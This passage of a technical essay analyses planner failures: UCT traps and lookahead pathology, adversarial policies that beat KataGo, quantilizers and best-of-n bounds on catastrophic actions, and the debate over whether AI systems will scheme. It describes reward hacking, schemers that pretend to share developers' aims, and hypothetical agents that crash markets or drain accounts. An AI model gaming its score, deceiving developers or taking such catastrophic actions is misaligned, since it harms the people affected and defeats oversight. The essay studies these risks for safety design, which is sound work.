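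More rollouts through the trap did not reliably correct its value. In a second test, UCT started from the trap itself, so every iteration examined it. At level 3 the trap's value soon fell to −1. At level 5 the value was still above −0.15 after UCT had used ten times as many nodes as minimax. At level 7 some runs found the win after about five times minimax's search effort, but several others failed. In the level-5 trap, UCT spent nearly 70% of its time on positions more than five plies deep, which it did not need to search.

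Playing strength depends on more than detecting traps. In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, Ramanujan and colleagues matched UCT against a minimax player that searched six plies ahead and scored unfinished games with a single random rollout. The minimax player could detect every level-5 trap, yet UCT scored 96% against it, counting draws as half, with a similar number of nodes. The minimax player had almost no information about quiet positions, which was a bigger handicap than UCT's blindness to traps.

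The comparison reversed when both players used GNU Chess's evaluation function. With 50,000 iterations, UCT was only about as strong as a two-ply minimax search. Part of the reason may be what Ramanujan and colleagues call soft traps, in which the opponent can force a large advantage rather than an immediate win. In 26 of 50 grandmaster games, they found at least one position where an eight-ply and a two-ply minimax search disagreed significantly about the value of the best move. This shows how often a shallow minimax search misses something but does not directly measure UCT's errors.

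### When more search makes the choice worse

In the D-chain, a planner needs an enormous number of rollouts to improve its first choice. Lookahead pathology is a different failure, in which the planner chooses well after a short search and worse after a longer one. Researchers first found it in minimax search around 1980. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2024) shows that it can also occur in UCT.

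Critical win-loss games are an artificial family of games in which every position is a win for one side. If the player to move is losing, every move leaves them losing. If the player to move is winning, one randomly chosen move is guaranteed to keep the win, and each other move loses it with probability γ, called the critical rate. At γ = 0 no move loses a won position, and at γ = 1 all but one do.

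They generated 500 games for each combination of settings and compared how often UCT chose correctly after 10 iterations and after up to 100,000. With γ = 1, more search made the choice worse for every branching factor, exploration constant and scoring method they tried. With γ = 0.9 this happened mainly when positions had many moves and UCT explored widely, and with γ = 0.5 it almost never happened.

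The cause is that good and bad moves lead to increasingly similar positions. Take γ = 1 and two moves per position, and count the share of positions that are wins for the player at the root:

| Level below the root | After the right move | After the wrong move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 25 |
| 4 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 |
| 5 | 37.5% | 31.3% | 6.3 |
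| 6 | 68.8% | 65.6% | 3.1 |

After the wrong move, the opponent can throw the win back, and after the right one the player can still throw it away. With b moves per position, the formulas in the longer version of the paper, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), imply that the difference shrinks at each level by the factor

$$1 - \gamma\left(1 - \frac{1}{b}\right).$$

With ten moves per position, the difference at level 4 is 0.1 percentage points for γ = 1 and 17 points for γ = 0.5, which is why the critical rate matters so much.

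A short search averages mostly over the top levels, where the difference between the two moves is large. A longer search adds far more positions from the lower levels, where the difference has almost vanished. In the two-move game, suppose UCT spreads its visits evenly and knows the true result of every position. The first level alone is then enough to identify the better move. Over three complete levels, the averages of the two moves differ by 3/7, or about 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. Over ten levels they differ by about 0.01, and a partly explored eleventh level can reverse their order.

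Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that UCT behaves pathologically at γ = 1, even with perfect evaluations, if its exploration constant is at least $\sqrt{N^3/(2\ln N)}$ for a budget of N nodes. For N = 1,000 that is about 8,500, whereas the plain UCT formula uses √2, so the theorem covers a planner that hardly uses its results. The experiments are stronger evidence because pathology appeared in them at much lower constants. When true values replaced the noisy scores, however, it appeared only at high constants.

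Minimax with alpha-beta pruning showed the same weakness, particularly for γ of 0.7 or more, so averaging is not the only cause. Minimax would always choose correctly if its scores were exact, but it fails in these games because the scores contain errors and nearby positions differ too much in value for a deeper search to correct those errors.

Whether real games resemble the artificial ones depends on their critical rates. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated these for chess with the engine Stockfish and found rates above 0.9 in about 40–50% of positions. But they classed every position as a win or a loss by the sign of Stockfish's evaluation. A move that turns a tiny advantage into a tiny disadvantage therefore counts as a losing mistake, even if the game would end in a draw either way. Their method probably overstates how often chess moves are losing mistakes.

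### Attacks on KataGo

Programs can fall into traps even in Go, where the player with more territory wins. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found two ways to make KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, lose suddenly. Ramanujan and colleagues had expected sudden endings to be very rare in Go.

Researchers trained an adversary by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. During its tree search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. The adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs, but it reaches positions that KataGo evaluates incorrectly.

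The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early. The adversary then passed too, ending the game while it was ahead under the scoring rules in use. This is a level-1 trap, since the adversary wins with its next move. Without search, KataGo lost 99.9% of these games, but with 32 or more visits per move the attack stopped working.

The second adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Search helps far less against this cyclic attack:

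| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The downward trend is clear over the whole range, but the difference between the last two rows could be chance, since each has only 50 games.

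The attack does not depend on the adversary's exact moves. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on a public server. In another game, against KataGo with 100,000 visits per move, he had surrounded the ring by move 122, when KataGo could still have defended it. KataGo resigned at move 210.

### Defences against the cyclic attack

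In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using cyclic positions as starting points for a small share of its training games, initially 0.08%. The original adversary soon won none of 50 games against KataGo with only 32 visits. But after further training against the improved networks, the adversary won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated nine rounds of training an attacker and training KataGo against it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, a different kind of network. New adversaries beat all three:

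| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions in training, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Cyclic positions in training, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Cyclic positions in training, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
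| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then forbids it to recapture. The attack is much less effective when KataGo searches more. The transformer result calls for some caution because that program needed about 32,768 visits to reach top human level, so it was much weaker than KataGo.

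The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, the new attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. However, the final attacker of the nine rounds won 42% at 65,536 visits with about a quarter of the defender's training compute. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a fixed attack takes few resources but the defence does not generalise, even to variants of the cyclic attack that look almost the same to a human.

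### How far the network is at fault

The main fault is in the network. KataGo loses every game to the cyclic adversary when it plays directly from the network's policy, without search, so search cannot be the source of the error. Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity on positions that differed by one stone, which completed or broke the ring. The activity differed strongly in a few channels of one layer, and training on cyclic positions changed those channels in a similar way. Since the transformer has the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play training, in which a program meets only opponents that share its blind spots.

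The search then fails to correct the network. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The search scores positions with the same network, so it detects the danger only in branches that come close to the capture. If 1% of the simulated lines reach such positions and score 0, while the rest score 0.99, the average is still 0.98. The policy prior can worsen this by sending few visits to the capturing moves.

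Minimax backups would remove this dilution but not the network's error. Any branch that stops before the danger becomes visible would still get a score near 0.99. KataGo's search depends on the network for both its priors and its scores, so the win rates cannot show how much of the remaining weakness comes from averaging.

### Possible remedies

One remedy is to combine UCT with minimax. Ramanujan and Selman (2011), in *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning*, studied Mancala, a board game in which both methods play well. They kept UCT's rule for choosing which branch to explore but gave each node the value of its best child instead of an average. With a simple evaluation function, this hybrid beat both ordinary UCT and alpha-beta search given the same number of nodes. This change is risky when the scores come from random rollouts, because a node may then take its value from a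 child that scored highest by chance. With such scores, averaging works better at nodes with few visits.

Ramanujan and Selman also found that their hybrid had its largest advantage over minimax in the part of the game where finished positions were rare. They suggest using sampling there and minimax where the game can end abruptly. Even there, minimax finds a trap only if it searches to the end of the forced line.

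A solver adds exact results to Monte Carlo tree search. When the search reaches a position where White is mated, the solver marks it as a proven loss for White. A position with Black to move is also a proven loss for White if at least one Black move leads to one, while a position with White to move is a proven loss only if every White move does. In the pawn example, the solver can set the capture's value to exactly 0 once the search has found the mate after each of White's ten answers, no matter how many earlier rollouts White won. The search still has to find those mates. A solver also does not help against soft traps or the capture of a ring in Go, because the game continues afterwards. With continuous actions, White has infinitely many possible answers, so the solver cannot check each one.

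A better value function can help the search detect a trap before playing it out. Ramanujan and colleagues report that in chess, UCT with GNU Chess's evaluation and 1,000 iterations scored 96.5% against UCT with random rollouts and 10,000 iterations. It was still weak by minimax standards, but stronger networks have since changed that. Tseng and colleagues note that Leela Chess Zero, which combines a transformer with Monte Carlo tree search, won a major computer chess cup in 2023. Traps therefore don't generally prevent tree search from playing strong chess. However, the KataGo attacks show that even a strong value function can be badly wrong in positions that never arose in its training.

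There is still no evidence of lookahead pathology in complete real games. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave that question to future work, and they found little or no pathology in UCT in an older family of artificial games. In Mancala, Ramanujan and Selman found that the deeper of two minimax searches always played significantly better. They reproduced an earlier result, in which a one-ply search beat a five-ply search, only in a modified Mancala that ended after eight plies. The effect disappeared when scores became more accurate deeper in the tree. KataGo also lost to the cyclic adversary less often when it searched more.

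## Whether a rare catastrophic action is ever considered

KataGo's losses came mainly from positions that its network scored wrongly. A planner that samples its candidate actions can select only from those it draws, and it might never draw the dangerous one. Sampling can therefore protect an agent from its own scoring errors, but only under conditions that capable planners often don't meet.

### The chance of drawing it

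*New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, gives the example of a stock-trading agent whose only goal is to make money. The agent would give a high score to a strategy that made a large profit by crashing the market.

Suppose such strategies make up a share p of the proposal distribution. As with the top fraction in random shooting, n independent draws all miss them with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance that the planner considers at least one is

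$$1 - (1-p)^n \le np.$$

The bound holds because np is the average number of catastrophic candidates among the n draws, and the chance of drawing at least one cannot exceed that average.

With p = $10^{-4}$ and n = 100, the chance is about 1% for one decision. Over 1,000 decisions with fresh candidates each time, the planner makes 100,000 draws, and the chance rises above 99.99%. The table gives the chance for n = 100 and several values of p:

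| Catastrophic share p | 1 decision | 100 decisions | 1,000 decisions | 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 1% | 63% | 99.995% | nearly 100% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| $10^{-8}$ | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

Considering an action is not the same as taking it. There are four cases:

| | The planner would score the action correctly | The planner would score the action too high |
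|---|---|---|
| The planner draws it | It rejects the action | It may select the action |
| The planner does not draw it | No harm, but it would have rejected the action anyway | No harm, and sampling may have prevented a disaster |

Leaving a catastrophic action out of the sample makes a planner safer only if the planner would have scored that action too highly. A planner that considers every action and scores each one correctly will reject the catastrophic ones, as long as it has a safe alternative.

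How often the planner misjudges such actions therefore matters as much as how often it draws them. Suppose p = $10^{-4}$, n = 100, and the planner has a 5% chance of giving a crash strategy the winning score when it draws one. The risk in one decision is then about 0.05%. If the scoring errors are independent between decisions, the risk over 1,000 decisions is about 39%. If instead there is a 5% chance that a fixed flaw makes the planner always misjudge these strategies, and otherwise it never does, the total risk is about 5%. Nearly all of that risk falls in the first few hundred decisions, because by then the planner has almost certainly drawn a crash strategy.

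### A safety argument that ignores the scores

If nobody knows how often the planner misjudges catastrophic actions, a cautious designer can assume that it always does. A safety argument then needs three premises:

1. Catastrophic actions make up only a small share p of the proposals.
2. The planner draws its candidates from a fixed base distribution.
3. The agent makes few decisions, so that the total number of draws, nT, is much smaller than 1/p.

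The agent therefore takes a catastrophic action with probability at most nTp. With p = $10^{-6}$, n = 100 and T = 100, the limit is 1%. This limit holds whatever scores the planner assigns, which makes it attractive when the scores come from a neural network that nobody fully understands.

### Quantilizers and the best of n draws

Taylor's quantilizer turns this idea into a rule for choosing actions. It ranks all actions by score, keeps the top-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution, and samples one in proportion to its base probability. If the cutoff falls partway through an action's probability, the quantilizer counts only the part needed to reach q. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a closed-form definition that handles ties at the cutoff in the same proportional way.

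Write γ(a) for the base probability of action a and Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability of choosing it. The quantilizer rescales a fraction q of the distribution so that it sums to 1, so it multiplies each probability by at most 1/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

A quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of acting from the base distribution, or 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. The designer needs to know only that the expected cost under the base distribution is acceptable, not the cost function itself.

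*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares choosing among many actions, one of them catastrophic, to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, but a strong optimiser might always pick the rotten one.

Choosing the best of n draws has a matching guarantee. The planner can select an action only if it draws it, which happens with probability at most nγ(a), so the same sum gives an expected cost of at most n times the base cost. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability. If no two actions have the same score, the planner selects a with probability

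$$F(a)^n - F^-(a)^n,$$

where F(a) is the base probability of scoring at most as high as a, and F⁻(a) is the base probability of scoring lower. For a catastrophic action with share p and the highest score of all, this equals $1 - (1-p)^n$, which is the chance of considering it. In the worst case, then, the planner takes the action whenever it draws it.

In the trading example, suppose the four kinds of strategy have these scores and probabilities:

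| Strategy | Score | Base | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Best of 10 | Exhaustive maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash the market | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Excellent trade | 12 | 4.99% | 49.9% | 40.0% | 0% |
| Good trade | 8 | 15% | 50% | 49.1% | 0% |
| Ordinary trade | 3 | 80% | 0% | 10.7% | 0% |

The ordinary, good and excellent trades contribute an average profit of 4.2 under the base, 10.0 under the quantilizer and 9.1 under the best of 10. Both selection rules more than double this profit, but they also raise the risk of a crash tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

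The quantilizer does better than the best of 10 because it is optimal among rules with this kind of guarantee, as MIRI reports. The whole cost might fall on a single action, so a rule that keeps the expected cost to at most 1/q times the base's, for every possible cost, must keep each action's probability to at most 1/q times its base probability. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score under that limit by raising the best-scored action to its limit, then the next, until the probabilities add up to 1.

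A planner can combine the two rules by drawing N candidates and picking at random from the best k. The probability of picking an action a is then at most N/k times its base probability γ(a), because a fills at most Nγ(a) of the k places on average. With k = 1, this is the best of N. With N = 10,000 and k = 1,000, the factor is 10. Drawing more candidates therefore need not increase the risk, provided that k grows in proportion to N.

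Researchers who apply best-of-n to language models usually measure drift from the base model by the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and base probabilities, weighted by the new probabilities. Beirami and colleagues show that this divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which earlier work had treated as its exact value. A small KL divergence does not by itself protect against rare catastrophes. A rule that raises the probability of a catastrophic action from $10^{-4}$ to 10%, and leaves the other actions in proportion, has a KL divergence of only 0.60. Best-of-4 has a slightly higher limit, 0.64, but takes the catastrophic action at most 0.04% of the time.

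The safety argument requires a limit on the largest ratio, not the average. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the Rényi divergences, which depend more on the largest ratios as their order increases. For best-of-n, the bound approaches ln n as the order increases, which matches a largest ratio of n.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, build such a limit into the selection. Their variant of best-of-n penalises the total probability by which the new distribution exceeds M times the base. If the penalty outweighs any possible gain in score, the ideal solution never exceeds that limit, so it is a quantilizer with q = 1/M.

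### What share of plans is catastrophic

A small p may not be reassuring when the goal is ambitious. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger considers a plan drawn at random from all writable plans, weighted by length, assuming only that it would achieve a superhumanly ambitious goal such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation (running a brain as software). He argues that carrying out such a plan would very probably kill everyone.

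He reasons partly that such a hard task usually requires knowledge and technology that would also make many other dangerous things possible. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it gathers resources and removes threats, and people depend on resources and can be threats. He claims that the vast majority of successful plans are deadly, not that all of them are.

His claim concerns plans that succeed, whereas p is a share of all proposals. Let f be the share of proposals that achieve the goal and s the share of those that are catastrophic. Then p is at least sf, which is tiny if f is tiny. But to have a 95% chance of finding a successful plan, the planner needs about 3/f draws, and the limit np becomes

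$$\frac{3}{f} \times sf = 3s.$$

Once a planner draws enough candidates to probably find a successful plan, its chance of catastrophe depends mainly on s, the share of successful plans that are catastrophic, rather than on f, the fraction of proposals that succeed. With f = $10^{-6}$ and s = 0.9, fewer than one proposal in a million is both successful and catastrophic. But a planner that draws 3 million candidates and picks a successful one without regard to its side effects will pick a catastrophic plan about 86% of the time. With s = 0.001, the figure is about 0.1%. A quantilizer with q = f has the same problem because it draws from the successful plans, and a share s of those are catastrophic.

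For ambitious goals, then, the dispute is about s. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reject arguments that infer probabilities from counts. They are responding to Joe Carlsmith rather than Bensinger. Carlsmith argued that training may well produce schemers, AI systems that pretend to share their developers' aims, because a wide variety of goals would lead to scheming. But their objection also applies to any claim that most plans of some kind are deadly.

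Belrose and Pope describe a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. About $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ ways of answering all 100 million problems agree with those examples, and almost all of them fail on new problems. Trained networks generalise, contrary to what counting would suggest, because training does not pick a function uniformly at random. They add that assigning equal probabilities gives contradictory answers, depending on how one divides the possibilities.

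The same holds for plans. Suppose 990 of 1,000 successful plans are deadly. If the planner draws them uniformly, s is 99%. If a learned policy gives each of the ten safe plans 10,000 times the probability of each deadly one, s is slightly below 1%. Bensinger's weighting by length is one possible measure, but no actual planner uses it.

Belrose and Pope also describe a hospital planner that draws N operation plans from a language model and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Even with a very large N, they expect it to choose plans that fool the classifier, such as constantly cleaning the operating room and never operating, rather than plans to hack the server or blackmail the administration. This is plausible for a classifier trained on ordinary medical records. The example gives a reason to expect a different kind of failure, but one that would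 still harm patients who need surgery.

Bensinger anticipates part of the objection. He argues that training on human data would not solve the problem if the resulting system could achieve such goals, because most ways of successfully imitating humans do not involve building anything like a human. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argues that most policies may be incapable of effective deception, but that assuming a very powerful AI already excludes those policies. Similarly, it matters little that most plans sampled from a learned distribution are harmless if none of the harmless ones achieve the goal.

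The objection defeats a pure count, but Bensinger's reasons about resources and threats do not rest on counting alone. Those reasons matter most for goals far beyond anything people have done. If people often achieve a goal safely, a distribution based on human behaviour contains many safe successes, so s is probably small. No one has achieved whole-brain emulation, so neither side has data on s for that goal.

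The choice of base distribution also matters for more modest goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* studies whether various decision rules tend to seek power, including quantilizers with a uniform base. A quantilizer multiplies the risk already in its base, so a base isn't safe just because it is random.

### When the base distribution moves

The limit nTp also fails if the planner changes its proposals in response to scores, as the cross-entropy method and MPPI do. Suppose an action is a push of some size, a push above 6 is catastrophic, and the score wrongly rises by one point per unit of force. MPPI starts with a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a temperature of 1. Under these settings, with enough samples, each round moves the mean up by exactly 1:

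| Rounds completed | Mean push | Catastrophic share of draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 in a billion |
| 3 | 3 | 0.13% |
| 6 | 6 | 50% |

The planner used the scores to shift its sampling from harmless pushes to gradually stronger ones until catastrophic pushes were common, so it never had to draw one by luck.

A learned policy prior can move in the same way, but more slowly, when a system such as MuZero trains it on its own search results. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 trained a new base distribution on its own choices and then quantilized again, the two steps together could multiply a catastrophic action's probability by 100. Six such steps could multiply it by a million.

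*Embedded Agency* also raises the worry that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it modifies itself or builds new agents. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer can avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if such delegation would be bizarre under the base distribution. The 1/q limit supports this only if delegation is rare in the base. Programmers write optimisation software every day, so a base that imitates them may give delegation a substantial probability.

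A quantilizer's designers also need a way to obtain its fixed base. MIRI's example weights actions by how likely a person is to take them, which a machine-learning model could predict. However, if the model assigns 99% probability to one action, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes that action at least 90% of the time and gains little from scoring the actions. In the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, an author replied that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

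### Harmful plans made of ordinary steps

A plan can be extremely rare even though each of its steps is common. Suppose ten routine-looking transfers from an employee's account would drain a company's funds, and each transfer has a base probability of 0.1 at its step. The complete plan then has a base probability of $10^{-10}$. A quantilizer that chooses among complete plans with q = 0.1 takes it with probability at most $10^{-9}$.

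A quantilizer that chooses one transfer at a time has a much weaker guarantee. At each step it can raise the probability of the harmful transfer from 0.1 to 1, so over ten steps it can raise the probability of the whole plan by a factor of $10^{10}$. If the score favours each transfer, the agent is certain to carry out the whole plan. Choosing the best of n actions at each step has the same weakness, with a factor of up to $n^{10}$.

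This is one reason why ordinary quantilizers, as Taylor found, behave poorly in repeated games. A designer can restore the stronger guarantee by applying the limit to whole plans. But the agent must then commit to a policy for the entire task, and the planner needs a base distribution over policies, which is harder to obtain than one over single actions.

### More decisions and cheaper candidates

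Even without such plans, the risk accumulates over repeated decisions. To keep it below 1% over the agent's lifetime when the score always misleads the agent, nTp must be at most 0.01. An agent that makes one decision per second makes 86,400 a day. With 100 candidates per decision, p must then be below about $10^{-9}$ for a single day of operation. Several copies of the agent would have to share the same 1% limit.

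The number of candidates can also grow. An agent that plans efficiently buys another candidate whenever the expected improvement is worth more than the computing time. Suppose scores follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The expected best of n scores is then

$$1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1n,$$

so the n-th candidate adds 1/n on average. If a candidate costs 0.01, the agent buys 100 of them. If computing becomes 100 times cheaper, it buys 10,000, and with p = $10^{-4}$ the chance of considering a catastrophic action in a single decision rises from 1% to 63%. Nobody has changed the base distribution or the score.

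An agent could use only as many rollouts as it needs to perform well, which by some measures is a small number. Beirami and colleagues prove that the best of n draws, as judged by the score, beats a single draw from the base at most n/(n + 1) of the time. Going from 100 to 10,000 candidates raises this limit by less than one percentage point, from 99.01% to 99.99%, but makes the limit on catastrophic choices 100 times weaker.

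But the win rate doesn't measure the size of each win. In the exponential example, the same increase raises the expected best score from about 5.2 to 9.8. An agent that competes for money or solves hard problems therefore has a strong reason to make that increase.

A larger n can also make the true result worse if the score is imperfect. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-n with a large n leads to reward hacking, selecting responses that score well without being good. Sriraman and Block find that a well-chosen n gives optimal win rates under their assumptions, but that too large an n still risks reward hacking. A designer who can measure true quality therefore has a reason to stop raising n early, but an agent that judges its progress only by its own score has no such reason. *Embedded Agency* describes a similar danger in quantilization, where raising the acceptable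 risk level seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until a failure that may be sudden.

A rule that limits the ratio N/k avoids this pressure, because the agent can sample more candidates without becoming more likely to choose a rare one. The rule lowers the expected score somewhat, so an operator facing competition may be tempted to relax it.

### Rare actions that prevent a disaster

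Sampling can also miss rare actions that would prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a power plant faces an emergency that only one unusual sequence of valve settings can stop. If that sequence has a base probability of $10^{-4}$, a planner that samples 100 candidates will miss it 99% of the time, even if it scores every candidate perfectly. Lee Sedol's move 78 against AlphaGo, which had a reported 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, was similarly rare and decisive.

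A quantilizer has the same limitation. With q = 0.1, it takes the life-saving sequence with probability at most 0.1%, even when it ranks that sequence first, because the 1/q limit applies to every action, good or bad. An exhaustive planner with correct scores would take the sequence every time.

Sampling more candidates can make the agent safer or less safe, depending on whether emergencies or scoring errors are more common. Let e be the share of decisions that are emergencies, and let m be the chance that the planner scores a catastrophic candidate highest. If rescues and catastrophic actions each have probability p of being drawn as a candidate, then when the number of candidates is small, each extra one adds about pe to the chance of a rescue and pm to the chance of a disaster. If the stakes are equal, more candidates make the agent safer only if e exceeds m.

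If one decision in 1,000 is an emergency, a wider search is worthwhile only if the planner misjudges fewer than one catastrophic candidate in 1,000. A surgeon's assistant or a reactor controller may face emergencies much more often than a trading program, so the same n can be safe in one job and dangerous in another.

Designers can reduce the conflict by adding known emergency measures, such as a shutdown, to every list of candidates, but this works only for emergencies they foresaw. Always listing these measures also makes the planner likely to choose one in normal operation if it wrongly gives it a high score, so they need to be safe to use by mistake.

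### Searching for catastrophic actions before deployment

Developers can look for catastrophic actions while mistakes are still harmless, rather than rely on those actions staying hidden. Taylor proposed a method for this, bandit learning with catastrophes. The learner must choose among K policies. During an exploration phase, it can try them in a simulator or ask human overseers to judge the actions the policies propose. It must then deploy one that almost never causes a catastrophe.

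A policy earns a reward of at most b in each situation and pays a penalty of 1/τ for a catastrophe, where τ is the tolerated risk. If the learner draws situations as often as they occur in deployment, a standard algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best, with probability 1 − δ, after a number of trials of order

$$\frac{K\,(b + 1/\tau)^2 \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

A small τ makes this number enormous, because the learner has to wait for rare situations to come up by chance.

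Taylor's method instead draws two situations per trial. The learner uses an ordinary one to measure the reward. It draws the other from a guess about where the policy would cause a catastrophe, then reduces the penalty, in a form of importance sampling, to correct for drawing such situations more often than they occur. The guess can be poor, but it must give every catastrophic situation at least 1/a of its probability among the policy's actual catastrophes.

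With a = 100, if the policy is dangerous, at least 1% of the draws from the guess lead to a catastrophe, so 299 draws are enough to give the learner a 95% chance of seeing one. If the policy fails in one ordinary situation in a million, the learner would need about 3 million ordinary draws for the same chance.

The method also caps the corrected penalty at a(b + ε), which replaces the 1/τ in the formula:

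$$\frac{K\,\bigl(b + a(b+\varepsilon)\bigr)^2 \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For b = 1, ε = 0.1, a = 100 and τ = $10^{-6}$, the number is about 80 million times smaller. Part of this gain arises because the standard algorithm is wasteful. If a catastrophe-free policy exists, the learner can test each policy repeatedly and discard it at the first catastrophe. The saving is then closer to a factor of 10,000, from 3 million draws to 299.

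Even with the cap, the learner rejects a dangerous policy. If a policy's true average penalty is at least b + ε, its capped average penalty is also at least b + ε, because the guess assigns enough probability to the catastrophic situations. Its total payoff is then at most b − (b + ε) = −ε. A policy with no catastrophes and non-negative rewards scores at least 0, so the learner prefers it.

Developers can test a sampled planner by giving it candidates that its base distribution would almost never propose and checking whether it scores the catastrophic ones too high. This lets them learn about its errors before the agent has made thousands of decisions. The test requires a judge who can recognise a catastrophe without relying on the planner's score. If the test uses the same flawed simulator as the planner, a crash strategy looks profitable in both.

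The guess must also cover the catastrophes that any policy under test could cause, including kinds nobody has thought of, and the learner must know how often each situation occurs in deployment. Finally, exploration must be harmless, because a system that can act outside its simulator during testing may cause the disaster the test was meant to find.

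## Rare catastrophic outcomes that rollouts miss

A planner can draw a dangerous action, simulate it many times and still rate it highly, because the danger appears in very few rollouts. Suppose an action leads to disaster with probability r = 0.001. The chance that m independent rollouts all miss the disaster is

$$(1-r)^m,$$

which is about 90% for m = 100.

Suppose the action normally scores +10 but has a 0.001 probability of a disaster that scores −10,000. Its true mean is 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10,000 = −0.01, so a safe action worth 5 is better. But if all 100 rollouts miss the disaster, the dangerous action averages 10 and the planner selects it over the safe one. If one rollout ends in disaster, the average drops to −90.1, so an average over 100 rollouts is never close to the true mean.

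More rollouts help, but slowly and unevenly:

| Rollouts of the dangerous action | Chance that the planner selects it |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 2,000 | 14% |
| 2,500 | 29% |
| 5,000 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 3% |
| 20,000 | 0.5% |

The error rate rises between 2,000 and 2,500 rollouts because one disaster among 2,000 lowers the average to just under 5, while one among 2,500 leaves it at 6.

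The spread of the results doesn't reveal the problem. After 100 rollouts without a disaster, every score is 10, so the estimated standard error is zero, although the true standard error is about 32. If the planner compares many such actions, it will also tend to pick one whose rollouts happened to miss the disaster.

### What clean rollouts prove

A clean record does set a limit on r. If r were so high that m clean rollouts had less than a 5% chance, the planner could reject that value of r with 95% confidence. The limit solves $(1-r)^m = 0.05$, which gives

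$$r \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{m} \approx \frac{3}{m}.$$

By the rule of three, after 100 clean rollouts (ones with no catastrophe), the probability of catastrophe, r, could still be as high as 3%, and the dangerous action could be worth anything from 10 down to about −290. It beats the safe action only if r is below about 0.05%, so the planner would need about 6,000 clean rollouts to justify choosing it.

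A cautious planner could score every action as if r were 3/m, but this changes its choice only if one of the actions is known to be incapable of causing the disaster. Otherwise, if the safe action has also had 100 clean rollouts, the rule lowers both scores by about 300 and the dangerous action stays ahead.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, apply the same reasoning to a car company for which one accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. They point out that the company would have to test for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that the accident rate is low enough. Even that many accident-free miles would give only 63% confidence, and 95% confidence would require 300 million, by the rule of three.

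Estimating r takes far more rollouts than bounding it. The standard error of the disaster rate observed in m rollouts is $\sqrt{r(1-r)/m}$. For this to be 10% of r, m must be about 100/r. For r = 0.001, that is 100,000 rollouts, of which about 100 would contain a disaster. For r = $10^{-6}$, the planner would need 100 million rollouts for a single action.

### When an early disaster misleads the search

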